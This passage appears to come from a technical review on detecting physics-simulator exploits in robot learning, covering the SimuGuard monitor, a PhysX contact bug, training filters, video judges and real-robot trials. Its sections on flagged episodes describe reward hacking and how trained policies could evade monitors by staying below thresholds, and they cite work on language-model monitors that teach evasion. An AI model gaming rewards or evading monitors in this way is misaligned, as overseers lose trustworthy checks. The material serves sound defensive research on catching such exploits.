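The momentum check is strict in free flight, where gravity changes the velocity by 0.05 m/s in a 5 ms step and any other change is an error. The check is weaker during contact, because a force the solver computes for a nonexistent contact still matches the motion it causes. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes would also pass if the monitor counted the force they applied to themselves as an outside force. The monitor should count only forces that have a source in the real world.

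Each tolerance has to allow for the engine's normal errors. A foot landing at 1 m/s on MuJoCo's default floor sinks about 7 mm, so a 5 mm penetration limit would flag ordinary footsteps. The tolerance on energy must be at least as large as the integrator's energy error. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted fifteen faults, such as wrong masses and swapped sensor readings, in copies of two simple benchmarks. Their checks on energy and fixed geometric relations identified the violated law in all fifteen cases, with no false alarms on two healthy copies. With slight noise in the readings, the checks identified the law in twelve cases. But the method needs small integration errors and does not cover walking robots with frequent contacts.

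Engineers can also look for faults before training begins. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) describes a program that repeatedly alters a simulation's starting state and checks whether the result obeys basic physical laws. The program found more than 5,000 inputs that produced wrong results in four physics engines, although many inputs can trigger the same bug.

### A can thrown out of a basket

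*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) traces how one kind of physics-engine error affects benchmark scores. In an episode of RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a 10 g can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can gained 2.4 J and flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

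The team built a monitor, SimuGuard, to find such contact artifacts. It records every physics step and applies three filters with the same thresholds for every task:

1. The contact filter looks for a sudden jolt: the object's velocity shifts by 0.35 m/s or more in a single 4 ms step. The object must also be moving at over 0.5 m/s and have been in contact with something during the previous 40 ms. Within 240 ms, the object must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly free for 16 ms or collide violently with its container.
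2. The gravity filter compares the object's peak speed over the next 0.1 s with the free-fall speed √(2g × drop height). It keeps the event only if the ratio exceeds 1.5. An object that has fallen 20 cm should reach 2 m/s, so it would need to exceed 3 m/s.
3. The carrier filter looks for bodies that touched both the object and the robot in the previous 40 ms, such as a basket that the robot pushes with bread inside. It discards the event if the object is less than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest of them.

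In a task where bottles are dropped into a bin, the gravity filter removed all 20 events that the contact filter had selected. On 60 episodes from six other tasks, it raised agreement with human labels from 39 to 58.

#### Replaying an episode with one change

SimuGuard can replay an episode exactly by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and repeating the recorded motor commands from the first step. Restoring a saved state partway through does not work in PhysX because the engine keeps hidden data about existing contacts, so trajectories restored that way drift apart by millimetres to centimetres. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, SimuGuard also has to restore the solver's starting guess at each step. All 400 episodes replayed with that guess matched the originals to the last bit, while none of the 33 replayed without it did.

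A rerun repeats the episode but changes one setting shortly before the artifact. Everything up to that point is identical, so any later difference comes from the change. The team reran 21 failed episodes that involved a can and contained an artifact. Of these, 18 succeeded with the depenetration velocity capped at 1 m/s, 14 with a can ten times as heavy, and 12 with more solver iterations.

#### An overlap that did not exist

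When the can artifacts began, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. Removing that overlap in one step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s. But the can had moved less than 1 mm during the step, and the parts reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart.

To measure the gap between two convex pieces, PhysX uses an algorithm called GJK, which narrows down the closest points with the help of small triangles. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, rejects a triangle as too thin to use when

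(2 × area)² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. This threshold is fixed, whatever the size of the objects. A right triangle with 1.8 cm legs already falls below it, and the small pieces of a basket wall produce such triangles. GJK then stops early and returns the wrong points. The next routine picks the wrong face of a piece and reports the gap plus the thickness of that piece as an overlap.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects right triangles of this kind only if their legs are shorter than about 0.35 mm. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed the contacts with the new value, all 20 false contacts they had traced disappeared, and four real ones remained.

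They also tested how engines respond to real overlaps. They placed the can in the basket in 300 poses, nearly all with an overlap at least 5 mm deep, and ran the simulation without a robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times as heavy | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
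| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, depenetration capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, depenetration capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default contacts | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts (8 ms time constant) | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

More solver iterations made the throws faster, probably because they removed more of the overlap within the step. MuJoCo's low figure depends on its soft default contacts, since stiffer contacts threw the can in 42% of poses.

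#### What the repair did to the scores

The team changed the threshold in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran new episodes of five tasks that involve containers. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 in the original engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, its score hardly changed (719 of 780, compared with 721). Five models also ranked in the same order in the repaired engine as on a real robot.

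Correcting old scores is harder. In the original 260 episodes of the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 216 times, or 83.1%. SimuGuard found artifacts in 40 failures and 19 successes. The team replayed these 59 episodes with a cap of 1 m/s on the ejected object for 0.3 s around the artifact. Of the failures, 21 now succeeded, and of the successes, 10 now failed, which gives

(216 + 21 − 10) / 260 = 87.3%.

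Dropping all 59 episodes instead would give 197/201, or 98.0%. That figure assumes that the dropped episodes were no harder than the rest.

The ten reversed successes come closest to showing a policy gaining from the error, because a can that is ejected sometimes lands back in the basket. This evidence is weak because the replay repeats commands that the policy chose for the original motion, and those commands may fail once the object moves differently. The study also audited policies that were already trained, so it does not show reinforcement learning exploiting the false contacts. Artifacts also appeared in RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, including 16 of the 22 that failed in the can task.

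Leaving the cap on for whole episodes changes the task. In another basket task, it cut LingBot-VA's successes from 18 to 10 out of 20. The repaired threshold removes only false contacts. In a separate PhysX test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and overlapped it by 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s with either threshold.

### How many flags are real

On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. SimuGuard was much less precise on two other PhysX benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where only 26% and 30% of the flagged episodes contained a real artifact. Many of RoboLab's false flags came from a shelf rack sliding on a table.

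Zhou and colleagues compared SimuGuard with three simpler rules on 4,800 RoboLab episodes, setting each rule to flag 15.9% of the episodes. Precision is the share of flags that mark real artifacts, and recall is the share of real artifacts that the rule flags.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Top speed | 20% | 65% |
| Largest velocity jump in one step | 19% | 62% |
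| Deepest penetration | 13% | 34% |

The recall figures are uncertain because the reviewer checked only 100 unflagged episodes and found one missed artifact. SimuGuard's advantage over a speed limit is modest. A speed rule tuned on the reviewed episodes slightly beat it on a combined measure of precision and recall, although tuning and testing on the same labels favours that rule.

Penetration depth works poorly as an automatic check because deep overlaps can be harmless. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushes them out, and they come to rest before the policy acts. A policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began with an overlap and in 94.8% of the others.

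A better test compares the growth of an overlap with the motion of the bodies. In one step, a real overlap can deepen by at most the distance the bodies move towards each other. On RoboDojo, 18 flagged episodes had an overlap that deepened by over 2 mm more than this distance, and 15 of them contained a real artifact. Among flagged episodes with contacts shallower than 3 mm, only 8 of 62 did.

Slow errors need their own rules. The artifact that SimuGuard missed on RoboLab was a remote control stuck to an open gripper. The energy check could miss this error because the robot's motors supply the work that lifts the object. The team then wrote a rule that flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of the 4,800 episodes. In 10 of the 20 clips the team checked, the object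 stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

### Monitors and filters in the training pipeline

SimuGuard is currently too slow for large training runs. It adds at least 7.5 ms to each physics step in RoboTwin's simulator. Bora's humanoid needed about 2.6 billion physics steps, so checking them one at a time would take more than seven months.

A monitor inside the engine can check many simulated worlds together. *Alloy* (2026) describes a physics engine that checks every world for invalid numbers, penetration, excessive speed, jumps in energy, and exceeded joint or buffer limits. The engine grades each world as OK, degraded or invalid. It returns an invalid world to a saved good state and freezes it while the others continue. The training program can use these grades to distinguish failures of the physics from failures of the policy.

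A flag from such a run may be difficult to investigate, because an exact replay needs a simulator that gives the same result from the same inputs. *GPUSimBench* (2026) reports that simulators running on graphics cards do not always do this. However, SimuGuard exactly reproduced all 110 RoboLab episodes that the team replayed on a graphics card, so each set-up is worth testing for repeatability.

Filters are more common when engineers collect simulated motion to train other models. *WorldContact* (2026) rejects trajectories with invalid numbers, solver failures, overlapping bodies or a bag that sticks to the gripper. *DexEngine* (2026) rechecks its recordings and excludes those in which an arm sinks more than 2 cm into the torso or the other arm. *LIMMT* (2026) filters the human motions that a humanoid will imitate. It starts each motion at 100 points, subtracts weighted penalties for faults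 such as floating and self-collision, and keeps motions that score at least 90.

A filter can miss severe faults because of how it combines its measurements. *RoboEdit* (2026), which turns videos of people into robot training data, limits penetration to 20 mm at the 95th percentile of a clip's frames. The filter kept 95.6% of 145,459 clips. In a 300-frame clip, the worst 15 frames could show any depth, so the same rule would miss an ejection that lasts one step. A weighted sum can also let one severe fault through if everything else is clean.

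*DiscoDemo* (2026) uses contact force as a penalty during training and as a filter afterwards. The penalty stops growing at 100 N so that rare spikes do not dominate the reward. The filter discards any trajectory in which unwanted contact force exceeds 50 N at any step or stays above 20 N for 150 ms.

### Judging motion from video

A model that analyzes video needs no access to the physics engine, but it can miss the cause of an error. The can's speed jumped within 4 ms, between two camera frames, so the video shows only the can in flight.

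*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested video models on 1,000 clips from games, half of which showed a physics failure. The best method, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models are much stronger, so this figure is a poor guide to what they could do.

Newer tests use AI-generated robot videos, in which objects vanish or pass through each other. *WorldPhy* (2026) includes a category for objects that keep following the gripper across a gap after release, much like the stuck objects in RoboLab. In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) combined object tracking and 3D geometry with a vision-language model to detect five kinds of violation. They compared the results with human labels for 761 videos. On a shared set of 130 tasks, their method ranked the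 video generators in the same order as the human annotators. But a method can rank generators correctly and still misjudge many single clips, which matters for a training monitor because it has to judge single episodes.

Human labels are not always a good standard either. *PP-Motion* (2025) shows examples in which the motion people labelled as better floats above the ground or sinks into it. Its learned score, which accounts for physical feasibility, ranked the other motion as better in those examples.

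A judge that is accurate before training can also fail once a policy trains against it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of task success rather than physical plausibility, but the problem is likely to carry over. A robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training, a visual judge scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training against this judge raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The judge's overall accuracy had looked good because most failures were easy to recognize. A plausibility monitor should therefore be tested on examples of the exploits it is meant to catch, not only on randomly chosen bad episodes.

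### What to do with a flagged episode

Discarding a flagged episode stops it from earning reward. But if the monitor catches 84% of the episodes that use an exploit, the other 16% still earn full reward, and training then favours the versions of the exploit that the monitor misses.

A penalty acts against the exploit directly. Suppose the exploit gains g, the monitor flags a share q of exploiting episodes and a share f of ordinary ones, and each flag costs P. The exploit still pays when

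g > (q − f) × P.

SimuGuard's results on RoboLab correspond to a detection rate q of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate f of about 0.12, so the penalty P would have to exceed 1.4 g, where g is the extra reward from the exploit. If the policy learned to trigger the monitor less often and q fell to 0.3, P would have to exceed 5.6 g. If q is no higher than f, no penalty can deter the exploit. A large P also makes the policy avoid ordinary motions that cause false alarms, such as dropping an object into a bin.

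As described earlier, terminating the episode early benefits a policy that is losing reward at every step. Restoring a saved state, as *Alloy* does, avoids this problem if the training program also removes the reward from the invalid steps.

All of these responses still allow violations that stay below the threshold. If an energy check tolerates an excess of 0.01 J per step, a policy could gain 40 J over the 4,000 steps of a 20-second episode without being flagged, enough to lift a 4 kg robot by a metre. A second limit, on the total excess over the episode, would prevent this. Similarly, a policy that stays just under SimuGuard's speed ratio of 1.5 can have nearly 2.25 times the kinetic energy that gravity explains. No study of a walking robot appears to have measured such evasion. In language models, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*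 (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that monitors with more influence on training suppress cheating better but more often teach the model to evade them. An engineer can therefore keep one check out of training and use it only to audit the finished policy.

It also helps to screen creatures before evaluation. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011) tested simulated creatures at this stage and discarded those likely to make the engine unstable. The paper notes that cheaters hold back the evolution of efficient movement and arise by chance much more easily than creatures with coordinated gaits.

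Repairing the engine removes the reward for the exploit, so training does not push the policy to hide it. For *dm_control* (2020), a set of simulated control tasks, developers ran several learning agents on every task and revised the task until the physics was stable and they found no more exploits. This search can miss exploits that a stronger agent would find.

A repair also requires finding the cause of the error, and it can change correct behavior too. RoboDojo's simulator produces similar false contacts on the graphics card, where the PhysX threshold is not involved, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet found the cause. In RoboTwin, the new threshold slightly altered ordinary grasps. When the team replayed the recorded commands in the repaired engine, 27 of 197 successful episodes without a flagged artifact failed. Replaying old recordings is therefore a poor test of a repaired engine,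 and the policy has to be run again in that engine.

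## Trials on the real robot

An automatic check catches only the violations its rules cover. Trials on a real robot don't depend on such rules, because the robot cannot move in physically impossible ways. These trials still come last because they are slow and because, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy that relies on simulator errors can endanger the robot and people nearby.

### From a hanging robot to a free run

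Engineers can reduce the risk by testing in stages, each of which exposes the policy to more of the real physics.

| Stage | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands on a suspended robot | Motors, delays, joint order | All errors in ground contact |
| Policy in control, torque capped | Violent reactions to real sensor readings | Errors that need full torque |
| On the ground with a safety rope | Contact, friction, balance | Falls that the rope prevents |
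| Free run | The complete behaviour | Conditions outside the test site |

In the first stage, the robot hangs with its feet clear of the floor and plays back commands that the policy produced in simulation. The engineer runs the same commands on a simulated robot held in the same way. Neither robot touches the ground, so any difference in how they move must come from the motors, the delays, the masses or the control software. An exploit that depends on ideal motors can fail at this stage. If the simulated foot vibrates rapidly and the real one barely moves, the gait is unlikely to work on the floor.

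A torque cap protects the gearboxes, but a policy trained at full strength may be unable to stand with the motors limited to 30%. A collapse at this stage therefore proves little unless the simulated robot stays up under the same cap.

In trials on the ground, a rope or crane catches the robot when it falls. A crane caught the ANYmal whose policy was trained without an actuator model. The rope should stay slack unless the robot falls, because a taut rope may carry part of the robot's weight and make it seem to balance. A force sensor can confirm that the rope is slack.

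### Finding the first divergence

At each stage the engineer logs the commands, motor currents, joint angles and body tilt, both in simulation and on the robot. For each signal, the log gives the first time at which

|real value − simulated value| > tolerance.

Repeating the same commands on the robot shows how much its motion varies from run to run, and the tolerance should be slightly larger than that. The clocks also have to be synchronized, because at a joint speed of 5 rad/s, a clock error of 10 ms looks like an angle error of almost 3 degrees.

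If the motor current diverges from the simulation after 40 ms and the joint angle after 60 ms, the motor model is the first thing to check. If all the joint signals match the simulation until a foot lands, and the body tilt diverges just afterwards, the contact model is more likely to be wrong. Later differences are harder to interpret because the policy reacts to the changed motion and sends different commands.

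The same kind of replay works for robot arms. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) shows a two-armed robot packing a box using identical commands in simulation and reality. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, replayed recorded commands to fit the joint stiffness and damping of a simulated arm. The simulated gripper had missed a drink can that the real one picked up, but it grasped the can after the fit.

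A failure on hardware shows that the simulator and the robot differ in some way that matters to the policy, but not which error is responsible or whether training exploited it. Once the logs suggest a likely error, the engineer can correct it in the simulator and run the same policy again. If the policy now fails in simulation too, the error was probably the cause. Training exploited the error only if it also raised the simulated reward.

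A successful run on the real robot does not rule out an exploit, as ANYmal's 1 m/s speed shortfall showed, so the engineer should compare scores as well as falls between simulation and the robot.

### How many trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

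p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When some trials fail, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true success rate. With an observed rate s, it runs between the two values of

( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 successes in 30 trials, the interval is 63% to 90%.

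Recent papers often report fewer trials than this for each condition. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) includes 1,115 real trials, but only five for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested each policy ten times on each of 18 real tasks, or 180 trials per policy. The best policy succeeded in 23 trials, which gives an interval of 9% to 18% for its success rate, and the runner-up succeeded in 13. If the trials were independent, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time.

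RoboDojo's procedure removes some other sources of error. Before each trial, an operator lays a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moves the objects until they match the picture. Three people then score the recording under a double-blind protocol. When the team repeated the whole test three times for three policies, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, although the rates on some tasks varied much more.

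Engineers should fix the number of trials in advance. A policy that fails 10% of the time has only a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. But an engineer who restarts the count after every failure has a 58% chance of getting 30 successes in a row within twenty attempts at such a run. Trials stopped for safety should count as failures. In RoboDojo, a policy called DM0 often moved so erratically that operators had to watch it closely or intervene, and leaving out such runs would make a dangerous policy look better than it is.

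Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes many hours. RoboDojo's 180 trials took 3.4 hours, or 67 seconds each including resets. At that pace, 299 trials take 5.6 hours and 2,995 take 56 hours, and the robot wears as it runs. If the robot runs one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second may do worse because of worn feet or warm motors. Alternating between the policies avoids this bias.

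### Testing the simulator along with the policy

Hardware trials can also show how far to trust the simulator. The engineer runs several policies in the simulator and on the robot, then checks whether the ones that do better in simulation also do better on the robot, as Kadian and colleagues did for indoor navigation.

Li and colleagues built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER for this purpose. They introduced a measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), that gives more weight to costly mistakes. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates,

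|R_i − R_j|,

and it is zero if the order is right. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 60% and 55% of the time. Swapping the last two gives an MMRV of 0.03, while swapping the first two gives 0.20.

Across six policy checkpoints on a Google robot, success rates in SIMPLER had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 with real success rates and an MMRV of 0.06 (lower is better). Prediction error on recorded demonstrations, a common way of choosing between policies, had a correlation of only 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.38. Inaccurate arm dynamics made SIMPLER's rankings worse on the can task, where replacing the fitted stiffness and damping with poor values raised the MMRV from 0.03 to 0.10.

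Newer comparisons are less favourable to SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe* tested five recent vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The tabletop tasks varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction or the object.

| Simulated benchmark | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
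| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.030 |

These figures are uncertain because they come from only five policies. A single correlation of 0.79 from five points has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to nearly 1. The team warns against reading the results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

*H2RBench* (2026) tests only four methods per task, so it pools 16 method–task pairs into one correlation. Pooling makes the correlation less noisy but can hide ranking errors within a task. Suppose two policies succeed on the real robot 90% and 85% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 15% on a hard one. If the simulator swaps the two scores on both tasks, it ranks the worse policy first each time, yet the pooled correlation is 0.99. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for each task, which would reveal the swaps.

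RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks do not match its 18 real ones, and its developers say it does not measure direct transfer. Ten policies appear on both leaderboards, and their rankings by average score have a Spearman correlation (which compares only the order) of 0.58. The policy that came second on the real robots was eighth of the ten in simulation. The different tasks could explain much of the disagreement, so the correlation is weak evidence about the simulator's physics. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which five models kept their real-world order after an engine repair, is more direct evidence about the physics.

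#### Why agreement can break down

SIMPLER's fall from 0.92 to 0.40 does not mean that the simulator got worse. The second study used a different robot and different tasks. The policies also differed. The 2024 set ranged from a barely trained checkpoint to a fully trained one, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. If the simulator adds an independent error to each policy's score, the expected correlation is roughly

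spread of real scores / √(spread² + error²),

with both measured as standard deviations. With an error of 12 percentage points, policies whose real scores have a spread of 30 points give a correlation of 0.93. Policies with a spread of 5 points give 0.38 in the same simulator.

Reinforcement learning inside a simulator creates a more serious problem, because training favours behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors, and the error is no longer independent of the score. SIMPLER's policies did not have this problem because they learned from real data. In the invented example of five gaits at the start, simulated and real speed have a correlation of 0.99 across the four sensible gaits. Adding the foot jitter, which training would select, lowers the correlation to −0.28.

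*A Practical Recipe* found a milder effect with imitation. Fine-tuning the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task made REALM's ranking more accurate, raising its average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. With 20 demonstrations, REALM predicted which disturbances hurt a policy most less accurately than it had before fine-tuning. The team attributes this to policies overfitting the simulated tasks.

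*Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for two policies on a box-turning task, both in simulation and on the real robot. The weaker policy succeeded 38% of the time in simulation and 35% on the robot, compared with 93% and 82% for the stronger one. The stronger policy in simulation was therefore also stronger on the robot, but its success rate fell by 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for the weaker one. Two policies are too few to establish that the gap grows with the score.

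A paired test is more useful if it includes policies trained in the simulator under test, saved at several points during training. If the simulated score keeps rising while the real score falls, further training is probably fitting the simulator's errors, and the engineer can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Hardware inside the search

Engineers can also use hardware trials to guide the search. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a method that learns where the simulator is reliable. The robot was a small quadruped with eight motors, and two numbers determined its gait. The score was the distance it covered in ten seconds.

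When they optimized the gait only in simulation, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the robot. The real distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 mm over ten runs of the search. The team then ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation to map the distance covered in each across all the gaits. The simulation map had four main peaks, but the robot map seemed to have only one important peak. Many gaits still covered more than 900 mm in both.

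The team's transferability approach looks for gaits like these without needing thousands of real trials:

1. Run a few gaits on the robot and measure how far each trajectory departs from the simulated one.
2. Predict this mismatch for untested gaits from three features of their simulated motion: distance, average body height and final heading. Tested gaits with similar features count more in the prediction.
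3. Evolve a population of 40 gaits towards two goals, a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.
4. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot and update the predictions.
5. After 200 generations, choose the fastest gait whose predicted agreement exceeds a set threshold.

Predicting mismatch between the simulator and the real robot can be easier than predicting performance. If the simulator throws robots into the air when their feet hit the ground, a limit on body height is enough to recognize the affected gaits, even if the fault in the contact solver is unknown.

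With about ten real trials, the method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and reality. These gaits also went farther on the robot than those from any of the alternatives, including simulation followed by local adjustments on the robot, and direct optimization on hardware with 20 trials. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one gait found this way covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The method did not find the best real gaits, which covered about 1.5 m.

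This evidence concerns the reality gap directly, but the search had only two parameters. A neural network can produce far more kinds of motion. A new exploit may be unlike any tested gait, or it may match tested gaits in height, distance and heading. In either case, the prediction would be little better than a guess. Testing the most unusual candidates helps, but it means running the strangest motions on the real robot.

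### Correcting a policy on the robot

Fine-tuning on hardware adjusts a policy that has already learned most of the task in simulation. In *ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026), an operator corrected a five-fingered robot hand by touch while the simulation-trained policy ran. The operator selected the fingers that were going wrong, and the software made them soft enough to push into place while the policy continued to control the others.

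Copying the corrected finger positions would reproduce the pose but not the grip force. The team therefore calculated new target angles from the measured fingertip forces:

target = measured angle + K⁻¹ Jᵀ f,

where f is the force on the object, Jᵀ converts it to joint torques and K is a chosen stiffness. The target lies slightly beyond the measured position, so the finger keeps pressing. A new policy then learned to imitate the corrected runs.

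A few minutes of correction per object raised the success rate for flipping an object in the hand from 14% to 86%. On a screwdriver task, average progress towards a full turn rose from 26% to 95%. Unlike the original policy, the new one could also sense fingertip forces, so the gain does not come from real-world data alone. The corrections fix misplaced contacts, but they don't show whether the original policy had exploited the simulator.

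Reinforcement learning on the physical robot needs no human demonstrations. The Open Ant learned to walk this way in about an hour. But the method needs many trials and a reward that the robot's sensors can measure. If the robot estimates its speed from its leg motion, spinning its feet on a slippery floor could register as fast running.

Choosing between policies on hardware also brings back the bias towards lucky winners. Suppose ten policies each succeed 70% of the time and each gets ten trials. The highest score will average about 90%. The engineer needs fresh trials of the chosen policy to get an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

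*AutoEval* (2025) automates real-robot testing and compares its results with tests run by people. Automation makes repeated trials easier to run, but training against an automatic success detector carries the same risk as training against the visual judge in the drawer task.

### Exploiting real physics

Training on hardware removes simulator errors, but the algorithm can still exploit physical effects that the designer did not intend. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through programmable switches. The goal was a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz without capacitors. Useful oscillators were so unlikely to arise by chance that the score also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise.

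Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other high-scoring circuits picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating steadily. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals stayed stable enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a high score.

The radio was physically possible, so the faults were in rewarding amplitude and always testing near computers. Other circuits depended on the laboratory in less obvious ways. One group of circuits stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope measuring their output, because the oscilloscope provided a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

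A robot trained in one laboratory could learn to rely on the laboratory's floor, the slope of the room or its safety rope in the same way. Trials on another floor and without the rope might reveal the problem, but more trials in the same laboratory would not.

A policy tuned on one robot may depend closely on that robot's motors and gears. Layzell's team saw a similar dependence in a circuit, whose frequency changed by as much as 30% when they swapped its transistors for nominally identical ones. An engineer who plans to deploy a policy on other robots should therefore include a second robot in the trials.
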